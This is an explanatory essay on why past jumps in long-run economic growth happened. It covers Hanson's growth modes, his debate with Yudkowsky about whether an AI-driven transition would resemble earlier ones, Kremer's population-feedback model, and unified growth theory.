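# What caused past jumps in the rate of growth, and whether the same causes will bring the next one

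## Four accelerations and the question of what caused them

Human population, output and abilities have grown enormously over millions of years, but at a very uneven pace. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes this history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Each period is a growth mode, in which the leading measure of capability, such as population or output, doubles at a roughly constant interval. A transition is the comparatively short period in which one growth mode gives way to a faster one.

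Hanson counts perhaps four accelerations. Animal brains began to grow about 600 million years ago, human foragers began to multiply about 2 million years ago, farming began about 10,000 years ago, and industry began about 200 years ago. These dates appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts by Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson called the era of brain growth very speculative and treated only farming and industry as reasonably secure.

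### Measuring growth over very long periods

A quantity that grows by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and one that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant. A population of 100 that doubles every 50 years grows to 200, then 400, then 800 over 150 years. It adds more people each time, even though its growth rate stays the same.

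In hyperbolic growth, also called superexponential, the percentage growth rate rises as the population or economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the simplest version as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is size, s is a constant and B measures how strongly the percentage growth rate depends on size. The equation gives ordinary exponential growth when B is zero. With B at one, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

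Hyperbolic curves have a poor reputation as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates and projected an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead, to about 1% a year by the time Roodman wrote. Economists still use hyperbolic curves because they fit the distant past surprisingly well.

Hanson measures growth by world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because population alone misses the growth of wealth in the industrial era. World product was about $50 trillion when he wrote for IEEE Spectrum. Nobody kept accounts in the Stone Age, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated world product back to 1 million BC from population figures, assuming that consumption per person had long stayed roughly constant. Hanson used DeLong's series but substituted newer estimates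 of prehistoric population.

The assumption is reasonable only in a Malthusian economy, where extra output leads to more people and income per person stays near a fixed level. Suppose a valley feeds 100 people, and its farmers learn to grow a fifth more food. After some generations the valley holds 120 people, who eat about as well as before. In such an economy, population is a fair measure of everything people can do, because better tools, new land and new crops all eventually lead to more people. In the last century or two, wealth has grown faster than population, so population is no longer a good measure.

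The forager population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over some 2 million years. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or roughly one every quarter of a million years. This rate is an average. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, so the steadiness of the growth between them is largely an inference.

### How large the jumps were

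*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) gives a doubling time for each mode of growth. Dividing each doubling time by the following one gives the speed-up from one mode to the next.

| Growth mode | What doubles | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | not known |
| Foragers | World product, estimated from population | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
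| Farmers | World product, estimated mostly from population | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | World product | 6.3 years in the fitted model; about 15 years observed | about 140 times (fitted) or 60 times (observed) |

The farming economy grew by less than 0.1% a year, while an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a little under 5% a year.

The figure for brains combines two trends in the fossil record. Since about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and brain volume divided by the two-thirds power of body volume has doubled roughly every 50 million. Together, these trends mean the largest brain has doubled every 34 million years, or about 16 times in all. Brain tissue is not economic output, as Hanson points out, so the first speed-up in the table divides a doubling time for brains by a doubling time for people.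 He includes brains because an economy of human-like creatures required a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain to evolve first.

Hanson observed a doubling time of 15 years for the industrial economy, but his preferred model implies that it will eventually fall to 6.3 years. In that model the farming mode blends gradually into the industrial one, and the new part of the economy does not outweigh the old until 2020. The 15-year figure would then describe an economy still in transition, and growth should have kept speeding up, but so far it has not. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than Hanson's 15 years. The observed figure, which gives a speed-up of about 60 times, is therefore safer to use.

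Even so, the steps are similar in size. The doubling time fell by a factor of more than two million from the era of brains to the era of industry, yet the separate steps of roughly 150, 250 and 60 are within a factor of about four of one another. There is no obvious reason for this, since one transition might have tripled the growth rate and another multiplied it by ten thousand. If the similarity is real, it is the main thing that a theory of the transitions has to explain. But the sample is only three ratios, or two if the era of brains is excluded.

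In a later version of the same paper, Hanson (2000) notes that the modes also resemble each other in total growth, with each enlarging world product by a factor of a few hundred. In the earlier version, foragers contribute 8.9 doublings, or growth of about 480 times, and farmers 7.6 doublings, or about 190 times. Brains do not fit this pattern, since 16 doublings make an increase of about 65,000 times. The transitions were also quick compared with the growth that preceded them. Farming took over in a few millennia, whereas the forager economy had taken more than 200,000 years to double. Industry took over in a few centuries, whereas the farming economy had taken about 900 years to double.

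Transitions are also very rare compared with the number of inventions people have made. Hanson places fire, writing, computers and plastics within one growth mode or another because none of them changed the long-run rate of growth. Between 1950 and 2003, a period of enormous technical change, world output grew fairly steadily, and he could find no short-term acceleration to attribute to any particular technology. People were always inventing important things, so that alone cannot explain why growth sped up.

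### Yudkowsky's questions

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing on their shared blog about whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that it would outstrip everyone else. Hanson argued partly from past transitions, which he projected forward to conclude that another was likely within a century and would probably resemble the earlier ones. On 18 November, in a post they later included in their book, Yudkowsky quoted the four dates and asked why these transitions occur, why they have been similar to each other, whether the same causes still operate, and whether we can expect the next transition to be similar for the same reasons.

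The questions reflected a disagreement about method. An outside view forecasts from the record of similar past cases, and an inside view forecasts from a causal account of the case at hand. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view does better on problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems", where people who reason step by step tend to be too optimistic. He worried about cases where the underlying causes change, and gave the example of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, the old rate of progress would be a poor guide to the new one.

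Hanson put the chance that the series would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, but he rejected the charge that he was relying on a surface analogy. He argued that every comparison keeps some features and ignores others, and that growth economists had spent decades working out which features matter when growth rates change. Judged by those features, he thought, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar. Yudkowsky thought this assumed most of what was in dispute, because putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading presupposes that they belong together. He wanted to know what justified the grouping.

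Yudkowsky seems right, at least about what the argument needs. The sizes of the past jumps are much better evidence about the next one if the same kind of cause produced them all than if they look alike by accident. Even a shared cause is not enough, because it may have stopped working. In the industrial era, for example, extra output has mostly stopped leading to a larger population. A theory that depends on that link could be correct about farming and still give no reason to expect another acceleration.

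### Three things people mean by "the cause"

Someone who asks what caused the Industrial Revolution may want to know what started it, what kept growth going at the new pace, or why it came when it did and not a thousand years earlier. The literature often treats these as one question. In *The Growth Groove Game*, a blog post about which innovations mattered most, Hanson asks what caused the key changes "or equivalently" what features sustain each growth mode. These are different questions, and his own guess about industry answers them differently. He suspects that networks of farming experts drove the first phase in Britain, and that networks of experts in other fields sustained growth once economic activity had moved away from agriculture.

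A cause cannot come after its effect, so chronology is the best test of claims about what started a transition. The earliest known writing appeared well after farming began, which makes writing a poor explanation for farming. Writing is also a poor candidate for starting industry, because it had existed for thousands of years with little effect on growth. Anyone who credits it must explain why it suddenly began to matter around 1800.

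Explaining what kept a mode going means explaining why growth was steady as well as why it was fast. People tend to try the most promising ideas first, which slows growth as the good ones run out. But a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds growth. Hanson supposes that these two tendencies roughly cancelled within each mode, though this leaves open why they balanced at a doubling time of 900 years in one era and 15 in the next. Roodman argues that steady positive growth essentially never occurs in the standard economic model once every input is allowed to respond to growth. Economists get steady growth by assuming it. If he is right, acceleration is normal and the long periods of steady growth need a special explanation.

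Hanson suggests two possible explanations for the timing of these transitions. A faster growth mode may be unable to start or sustain itself below a certain size, density or level of technique. Alternatively, people may stumble on a new mode by chance, and the number of chances grows with the economy. Both explanations imply that a transition comes roughly when the economy reaches a certain scale, and neither requires us to know which invention began it.

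The distinction matters for explaining the resemblances between transitions. The size of a speed-up depends on how fast the new mode can keep growing, and the number of doublings before the next transition depends on when that transition comes. Even a well-supported account of what triggered a transition does not by itself explain either.

Four explanations are worth considering. Hanson argues that each transition brought a new way of spreading innovations, which could not work until the economy had grown large enough to support it. A second explanation, formalized by the economists Ronald Lee and Michael Kremer, is that more people find more ideas and more ideas support more people, so growth accelerates on its own and the separate transitions may be only minor variations in one continuous acceleration. Yudkowsky focuses on the processes that search for better designs, such as natural selection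 and human thought. He argues that improvements usually accumulate while the process itself stays the same, and that the pace changes on the rare occasions when the process improves. Finally, there may be no common cause. Brains, foraging, farming and industry may each have begun growing faster for separate reasons, with the similar ratios due partly to coincidence and partly to rough data.

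## Hanson's explanation: new ways to spread innovations, each needing a larger economy

Some part of an economy is always growing much faster than the rest. A new industry may double every few years inside an economy that takes decades to double. Hanson noted in his paper on growth modes that almost all such industries slow down when the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the rest of the economy so much that the whole economy begins to grow at its pace. Hanson thinks each transition was one of these rare cases, set off by a better way to share and build on innovations.

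### A fast sector inside a slow economy

Suppose an economy doubles every 1,000 years, and a new sector one-thousandth of its size doubles every 15. The sector needs about ten doublings, or 150 years, to grow a thousandfold. The old economy also grows slightly in that time, so the new sector overtakes it after about 152 years.

| Years elapsed | New sector's share of total output | Yearly growth of the whole economy |
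|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 152 | 50% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 90% | 4.2% |
| 250 | 99% | 4.6% |

Someone measuring only total output would notice little for most of the first century. Over the next hundred years, the growth rate rises about ninefold. This change takes far less time than the old economy needs to double, but several times longer than the new sector needs. Hanson describes the real transitions the same way in *The Growth Groove Game*. A transition can therefore look abrupt in total output even though the old economy and the new sector both grew steadily throughout.

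The cause may also come long before the acceleration. A sector that started at a millionth of the economy's size would need about 300 years to overtake it. Hanson sees a similar delay in farming. His fitted transition falls around 5000 BC, but by then people who lived on domesticated plants and animals had been multiplying for several thousand years.

In this example the two parts of the economy do not affect each other. Hanson's preferred model lets them interact, using a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. Total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the old part, y is the new part and a measures how far one replaces the other. When a is 1, output is the sum of the two parts. If a is higher, the new part replaces the old and the changeover is sharp. If a is lower, each part makes the other more useful and the changeover is slow. Hanson's best fit gives 2.4 for farming,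 which competed with hunting for the same land and labour. For industry it gives 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology then improved the farms.

These values imply how long each transition lasted. In the model, the growth rate of the whole economy is an average of the old and new rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. The weight on the new rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. The transition to farming therefore took only 1% of the foragers' doubling time. The transition to industry took almost half of the farmers' doubling time, so it was quick relative to earlier growth only by a loose standard.

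### Why most fast growth stops

In an IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson explains why a fast-growing sector usually fails to speed up the rest of the economy. The computing power that a given price could buy had doubled every couple of years, yet owners of personal computers noticed only a small improvement in word processing when they replaced their machines. Rapid progress in a whole industry also has a limited effect, because in rich countries farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a small percentage of economic activity. Even a radical form of nanotechnology, he argued, would do no more than slash the cost of capital for manufacturing, which came to less than 10% of American output.

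If something people spend a tenth of their income on became free, they could buy about 11% more of everything else. That is a large gain, but it happens only once, because the price can't fall any further. To raise the growth rate permanently, a change has to speed up improvement in nearly every kind of work.

Most improvements are also small. In the same article Hanson attributes most of them to the people who build and use things, so the more people use something, the better it tends to get. He wrote in *Meta is max*, a June 2008 blog post, that even a famous invention like the computer needs scores of supporting inventions before it fulfils its potential. If growth comes from an enormous number of small improvements, one more improvement, however good, cannot change its pace unless it makes all the others arrive faster.

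Hanson calls such a change a meta-innovation, and he attributes each of the four accelerations to one. He thinks the first farmers were mainly "better at getting better faster" than their immediate ancestors, and not much better at getting food. If he is right, people who looked only at living standards or tools at the start of a new mode would have seen little sign of the growth that followed.

### Why faster growth had to wait

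A new mode of growth may need a minimum size, density or level of technology before it can begin. This scale threshold is the simplest explanation Hanson finds in the economic literature for why people who were capable of faster growth did not achieve it earlier.

If a journal about land drainage needs 500 subscribers to cover its costs, and one person in 100,000 wants to read it, it can survive only if it reaches a population of 50 million. In a smaller market, the experts exist but have no journal. Cheaper printing or faster post would lower that threshold, so reaching it can depend on technology as well as market size.

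If a transition happens when output reaches a threshold, a faster-growing economy gets there sooner, so transitions come closer together in years even when each mode contains a similar number of doublings. But for each mode to multiply output by a similar amount, the thresholds have to be separated by similar ratios. If farming became possible at 400 times the output of the first foragers, industry would have to become possible at a few hundred times the output of the first farmers. The idea of a threshold doesn't require this, and the gap could as easily have been tenfold or a millionfold. Hanson did not claim to know why the spacing was similar, and in IEEE Spectrum he attributed it to "some as yet unknown reason".

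In the version of Hanson's explanation where people find new modes by chance, the growth rate affects how large the economy gets before the next discovery, though Hanson did not work out the arithmetic. In an economy that has long grown steadily, total past output is about equal to current yearly output divided by the growth rate. Suppose each unit of output gives people one try, and finding a new mode takes 100,000 tries on average. An economy growing at 0.1% a year has made that many tries by the time its yearly output reaches 100. An economy growing at 5% a year spends less time at each size, so it does not reach 100,000 tries until its yearly output is 5,000. An economy that grows 50 times faster therefore reaches 50 times the size before the next discovery.

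On this version, each mode should enlarge output by about the same factor as it sped up growth. Farming fits well, since it grew about 250 times faster than foraging and enlarged world product about 190 times. Industry fits badly, since it sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 140, but output has already grown about a thousandfold in the industrial era (ten doublings, by Hanson's count) without another mode appearing. Luck could account for part of the difference. If tries succeed at random, one search in ten ends before a tenth of the average number of tries, and one in ten takes more than twice the average. Later modes may also be harder to find, in which case the assumption behind the predicted match is false.

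Day and Walter built a similar formal model in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. In it, an economy passes through several phases as population, technology and social infrastructure interact, and they calculate the chance of switching from one phase to another. Unlike Hanson's formula for world product, their model also allows collapse.

### What spread faster at each step

Hanson suggests that culture may have been the new way foragers spread innovations. Genes pass only from parents to children, but anyone watching can copy a new way to make a spear. In *The Growth Groove Game*, he suggests that new mental features made it easier to pass on behaviour this way. Big enough brains were probably necessary. Language and large social groups helped, though he is unsure whether people needed either.

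The threshold in this case would be a mental ability. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), humans began to advance much faster than other species once their ability to store knowledge in culture passed a certain point. The notes draw on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Hanson later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that several modest improvements to the brain seemed to have produced culture and language, with no clear change in its architecture. If so, small changes in the brain had a large effect on growth, as one would expect near a threshold.

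Hanson suggests that farming innovations spread through the domesticated plants and animals themselves. A farmer who receives a better variety of wheat can reproduce the improvement by planting the seed, without understanding how anyone produced it. The gains could also be much larger than those from ordinary tools. Better seeds might let people settle a new territory, while better shoes usually help only a little.

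Farmers also lived closer together, stayed in one place, owned more heavy equipment and traded over long distances, all of which should have helped ideas spread. Hanson hesitates to treat these factors as the main cause because people had traded over long distances well before farming, and foragers at rich fisheries had settled in fairly dense groups without starting to grow at the farmers' rate. Anyone who thinks density was crucial has to explain why it began to matter only at higher densities than these foragers reached.

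Hanson suggests that networks of specialists caused the jump to industrial growth by spreading innovations in a new way. Seeds and tools had mostly spread from one farm or village to the next, but a chemist could write directly to a chemist in another city. Hanson thinks science offered a prestigious example, which people in other fields copied by forming their own networks, and that the discoveries of the Scientific Revolution had little direct effect on early industry.

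Hanson's evidence for this comes from counts of scientific journals. If a new mode begins as a small sector growing at its own fast pace, something in the old economy should already have been growing at the industrial rate before industry took over. Hanson looked for things that doubled every 6 to 15 years, the range his two models gave, and found a match in Derek de Solla Price's measurements of the growth of science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). The number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product was taking around a century to double. Between about 1650 and 1750, journals and scientific societies had doubled roughly every 30 years.

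The strongest part of this evidence is the timing. The number of journals was growing at the industrial rate well before the world economy was, so that growth cannot simply have been a product of industrial wealth. The matching rate is weaker evidence. By Price's figures, the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every ten. Hanson notes that broader measures of science grow faster and narrower ones grow slower, so someone looking for a particular doubling time has a good chance of finding a measure that fits. Scientific publishing also never became a large part of the economy, unlike the new sector in the worked example. At best, the number of journals is a sign of something much broader that was growing at the same time. Hanson wrote that the coincidence supports his view "though only weakly".

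### The rule about dates, and its loophole

Hanson argues in a blog post that if someone proposes a feature as the cause of a jump, their account of when it became important has to fit what we know about when it was common. His example is writing, which came too late for farming and very early for industry. Anyone who thinks writing caused the jump to farming has to predict that archaeologists will find much older writing, and also explain how writing made farming possible and kept it growing faster. To credit writing with the jump to industry, they would have to claim that it did little for growth until it reached a certain level and a great deal afterwards.

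The rule is useful for eliminating causes that came too late. It is much weaker against causes that came early, because their defenders can argue that they mattered only after passing some threshold. Literacy, trade and cities, for example, all existed before the Industrial Revolution, but a defender of any one can say that it had only then become common enough to matter. Hanson is right to demand evidence for such a claim about writing. But his general account of why growth modes start when they do also relies on thresholds, so his own candidates should meet the same standard.

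Hanson's examples fit this explanation to varying degrees. For foragers, he proposes a threshold in the ability to copy behaviour but gives no measurement of where it lay. In the blog post *Growth Mode Jump Example*, he welcomed a model in which people could maintain complex skills only above a certain population density, as a concrete example of one growth mode reaching a level that triggers another. He conceded that the change did not clearly speed up population growth until farming arrived. He also asked whether farming had needed a higher density, a minimum stock of technology "or what", but did not answer.

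In the case of industry, Hanson's specialist networks seem new if they include only journals and scientific societies, but *Bottom up or top down* (2018) points out that craftsmen's networks had long spread small improvements. Hanson therefore needs to show either that the newer networks did something the craftsmen's could not, or that they had grown large enough for their effects to change.

Hanson has been open about the uncertainty. After listing some two dozen possible causes of human growth, from fire to patents, he wrote that "we just don't know" which mattered most, and he ended by asking readers for a better-supported explanation. In IEEE Spectrum he said that nobody knew precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. He sounds more confident in Open Philanthropy's notes, which record his view that new systems of communication between experts were the "primary cause" of the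 Industrial Revolution, ahead of any invention such as the steam engine. The wording is the foundation's, and the notes give no new evidence for the stronger claim.

### Innovation in a shrinking economy

Hanson's later posts apply the link between size and innovation to a world with a falling population. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, from August 2023, he imagines an economy that peaks and then declines without changing its growth mode. If it falls to 40% of its peak, people have only 40% of their former resources to look for new ideas, and they have already used the easier ones. Innovation should then be no more than 40% as fast as before.

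He supports this with a model by the economist Chad Jones, whose paper *The End of Economic Growth* examines what happens when population growth turns negative. Output is Y = A^a·N, where A is the level of technology and N is population. Technology improves at a rate proportional to N^b·A^c. If population falls at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero, and income per person levels off.

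Hanson says that innovation "grinds to a halt" in such an economy. A reader objected that it would only slow down, since the remaining people would still have ideas. In the model, innovation does continue every year, but the yearly gains shrink so quickly that their total is finite, so technology never passes a fixed ceiling.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how far away that ceiling is. He assumes that innovation is proportional to output, and that the economy doubles every D years until it peaks, then halves every H years forever. Total output during the decline equals what a still-growing economy would have produced in D·log₂(1 + H/D) years. He takes D as about 24 years, the average since 1980, and H as 60 years, which corresponds to about 1.5 children per woman. The decline then yields as much innovation as about 43 more years of growth. Adding 30 years of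 growth before the peak gives a total of about 73 years' worth. Other assumptions about fertility give totals between 58 and 92 years. Human-level AI could remove the limit by replacing the missing people, though Hanson expects it to be hard to build in time.

In these posts, Hanson expects innovation to fall during the decline even though networks of experts would survive, at least for a while. On his account, then, a way of spreading ideas cannot by itself set the rate of growth. It determines how much innovation an economy of a given size can achieve, and the economy has to keep getting bigger for growth to continue at a steady rate.

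By the autumn of 2026 Hanson was writing mostly about cultural drift, his term for cultural change that no longer reliably makes a society better adapted. One post, from 29 September, is titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. This matters for his older explanation because a faster way to spread changes will also spread bad ones. It produces growth only if people, or competition between groups, also select which changes to keep.

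### Does "better spread" explain the transitions?

This explanation risks being circular, because Hanson identifies meta-innovations by looking for sudden rises in growth. If a meta-innovation is whatever made innovations accumulate faster, saying that one caused the Industrial Revolution adds almost nothing to saying that growth sped up. The explanation has content only if we can identify a particular way of sharing innovations without looking at the growth rate, and show that it changed before growth sped up.

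Industry comes closest to passing this test. We can count journals and societies without knowing anything about world product, and they were spreading before growth took off. In the forager case, culture is a real alternative to genes as a way to spread innovations, and we can describe the difference without mentioning population. But the forager population took more than 200,000 years to double, and even a better spear that spread only one kilometre a year would cross 5,000 kilometres in 5,000 years. Ideas could have crossed continents many times while the population doubled, so the speed of their spread can hardly have limited growth. Foragers may instead have had few useful ideas, or kept losing the ones they had.

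Hanson's explanation can fit this if it covers finding and keeping innovations as well as spreading them, but then almost any cause of technical progress would qualify. The farming case broadens it in another way, by bringing in the value of what people shared. A seed is easy to pass on, but Hanson's main argument is that new plants and animals were worth much more than new shoes or arrows. That could be true even if farmers were no better at sharing than foragers had been.

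The threshold also doesn't explain why the jumps were similar in size, since it affects only when a faster mode can begin. To explain why growth sped up 250 times with farming, we would need to know how much more useful the average innovation became, how many more innovations people found and how many more survived. To explain the 60-fold speed-up with industry, we would need the same figures for a world with journals and scientific societies. Hanson gives none of these figures, and replacing genes with culture, or village gossip with letters between chemists, gives no reason to expect speed-ups that differ by only about a factor of four.

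## The feedback explanation: more people find more ideas, which feed more people

Growth may have sped up without anything new happening at each transition, whereas Hanson's explanation needs a new way of spreading ideas each time. People invent things, their inventions feed more people, and the extra people invent more. If this loop has run for as long as people have been inventing, growth should have been speeding up the whole time. Hanson's modes may then be stretches of a single acceleration that look separate because the records are coarse.

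Suppose each doubling of a population takes half as long as the one before, and a historian divides the record into periods of eight doublings. The population grows 256-fold in every period, and the average doubling time in each period is 1/256 of the previous period's. The historian would see a series of growth modes with identical speed-ups, even though there was never a transition. Hanson's figures for foragers and farmers roughly fit this pattern, since the factor by which the population grew in each mode was not far from the factor by which growth then sped up.

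In Hanson's account, the growth rate stays steady for most of each period and then jumps. Under the feedback explanation, the rate should instead rise throughout the period.

### Kremer's model

Ronald Lee published a model of this kind in 1988. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, simplified it and tested it against a million years of population estimates. He starts with output, which depends on technology, people and land:

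Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much extra workers add. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to one. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land.

Next comes the Malthusian assumption that population adjusts until income per person returns to a fixed level, ȳ. Technology therefore determines how many people there are:

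p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, doubling the level of technology eventually lets the same land support eight times as many people, because having eight times as many people on that land halves what each person produces.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, so everyone can benefit from each one. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·p, where g is research productivity per person. By the second equation, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so:

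growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α)

The percentage growth rate is proportional to the size of the population. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to one.

Lee had relied partly on Ester Boserup's idea that people adopt better techniques when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that people should then try less hard to invent as they get richer, whereas incomes and the pace of invention have tended to rise together. His model does not depend on this pressure, because a larger population contains more potential inventors.

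### How strong the feedback is

How sharply growth accelerates depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a population of 5 million grows by 0.04% a year, which would double it in about 1,700 years. If the growth rate is proportional to population, 500 million people grow by 4% a year, which would double them in 18 years. If the growth rate rises only with the 0.55 power of population, the same hundredfold increase in people raises it about 12.6 times, to 0.5% a year, and doubling takes about 140 years.

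An exponent below one can arise because ideas get harder to find. In a more general formula, which Kremer takes from Chad Jones, the yearly addition to technology is g·p^ψ·A^φ. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps further invention, and ψ is below one if inventors duplicate each other's work and above one if they help each other. Population growth then varies with population to the power ψ − (1−φ)(1−α). If every inventor adds the same fixed amount however advanced technology already is, φ is zero, ψ is one and the exponent is α, or about two-thirds. Each 1% improvement then takes more work than the last, but growth still accelerates because the number of inventors rises faster than the work required.

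Kremer's estimates of the exponent range from 0.91 to 1.43, while Roodman gets 0.55 from world product since 10,000 BC. In Kremer's simplest test, which covers 37 periods, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The fitted line passes close to the origin, as his model requires. If technology had improved at a fixed rate regardless of population, the line would be flat.

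Kremer argues that technology speeding up its own growth, with population merely following, cannot explain the record. To produce the same curve without any effect from population, φ would have to be about four. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so if φ were four, it should have ended up improving eight times as fast, and it did not.

Kremer's line fits the data well overall, but it has a large error in the early farming era. It implies growth of about 0.003% a year for a population of 5 million, while his estimate for the thousand years after 5000 BC is 0.034%, more than ten times higher. This error barely affects the fit because a gap of 0.03 percentage points is tiny next to the changes of the twentieth century. Kremer defends the method by arguing that early growth was certainly very slow, whatever its exact rate. That is reasonable for his purpose,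 but a tenfold error is serious for Hanson's question, which is about ratios between growth rates.

The same estimates also show something like a step. Growth rose more than sevenfold around 5000 BC, when the population had increased only from 4 million to 5 million. By AD 1 the population was 34 times larger, but growth was only about two-thirds faster than it had been after 5000 BC, though it had been higher for a time in between. Kremer prefers to average over longer periods, which reduces the effect of plagues and wars. He gets growth of under 0.0008% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Growth rises each time, but the first increase is about 50-fold and the second only twofold.

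The early numbers are too rough to settle the matter. Kremer took most of them from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who seem to have assumed that populations rose after a great invention and then levelled off, and who may have built those plateaus into their estimates. Kremer also finds signs of a break around 1800 in some of his tests but not others. He suggests that people may have become more productive at research around then, or that a group of related inventions may have appeared together. Either would mean that something besides population had changed.

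### Peoples cut off by the rising seas

Kremer's second test compares separated regions rather than relying on the shape of a curve. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions, so people on either side could no longer exchange ideas. If the regions began with similar techniques and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have had better technology by 1500.

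| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 | not calculated |

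The regions' technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were foragers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions with survivors falling into this order would be only 1 in 24.

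A 1 in 24 chance is not very small, and the calculation leaves out everything else that goes with land area. A larger landmass has more climates and more wild species that people might domesticate, so its inhabitants could have advanced faster even if the number of inventors made no difference. Land quality also varies. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate, so Tasmania may have had a real disadvantage despite the similar densities in the table.

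The model also gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual population density. To match the Old World, Kremer has to assume that each extra billion people adds about 3.4 percentage points to yearly growth, over six times the figure from his test on world population. When he starts with more people in 10,000 BC and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the model's density for the Americas is about 0.2 people per square kilometre, which is closer to the real figure. The comparison therefore supports the claim that small, isolated populations fell behind, but provides little evidence of how strong the feedback was.

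We should not expect the same pattern among modern countries. Belgium, to use Kremer's example, has far fewer people than Zaire, but Belgians can use inventions from everywhere. Even long delays in copying ideas do not matter over thousands of years, as long as the ideas eventually arrive.

Tasmania's history suggests that the model should include forgetting. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. If people forget a fraction d of their technology each year, it grows at the rate g·p − d, which is positive only when the population p is larger than d/g. Below that size, techniques disappear faster than people invent new ones. Kremer notes that forgetting could produce several stable states and even extinction, though he doubts that it mattered much for the world as a whole. Including it gives the smooth feedback loop a scale threshold of the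 kind Hanson's explanation requires.

### How gradual causes can produce a sudden break

Kremer's simple model does not explain why income per person stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose so quickly. Several economists have tried to explain both the flat period and the rise with one set of equations, an approach called unified growth theory.

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) adds education to the loop. While technology changes slowly, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, and schooling is hardly worth its cost. Population can therefore grow gradually for millennia with little visible effect on schooling or income. Faster change makes parents' knowledge outdated and gives an advantage to people who can judge new methods. Once the population passes a certain size, technology changes fast enough for parents to start paying for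 education. This starts a second loop, in which educated children improve technology faster still, making education even more valuable.

The dates only partly fit this. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Most of the increase came after industry was well established, so education better explains why growth continued than why it started. The role of population also depends partly on the assumptions chosen. Galor and Weil acknowledge that if the value of schooling rose with the level of technology, rather than with how fast technology was changing, the same kind of take-off would happen even with a constant population.

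*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) models the jump in growth without assuming that more people find more ideas. In its economy, a single product can be made in two ways, only one of which needs land. At first only the land-using method is worth adopting. It improves, but population growth absorbs the gains and living standards stay the same. Once technology has advanced far enough, the other method becomes profitable, and living standards rise because extra people no longer have to share a fixed amount of land.

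Suppose, for example, that a worker without land could produce half of what a farm worker earns, and that this amount rises by 0.5% a year while farm incomes stay flat. Nobody uses the landless method for about 140 years. After that it pays better than farming and keeps improving, so incomes begin to rise even though the rate of improvement has not changed. Hansen and Prescott thus show how steady progress can suddenly start raising living standards once it passes a threshold. They assume this progress rather than explain it, so we cannot learn from their model whether a larger population caused it.

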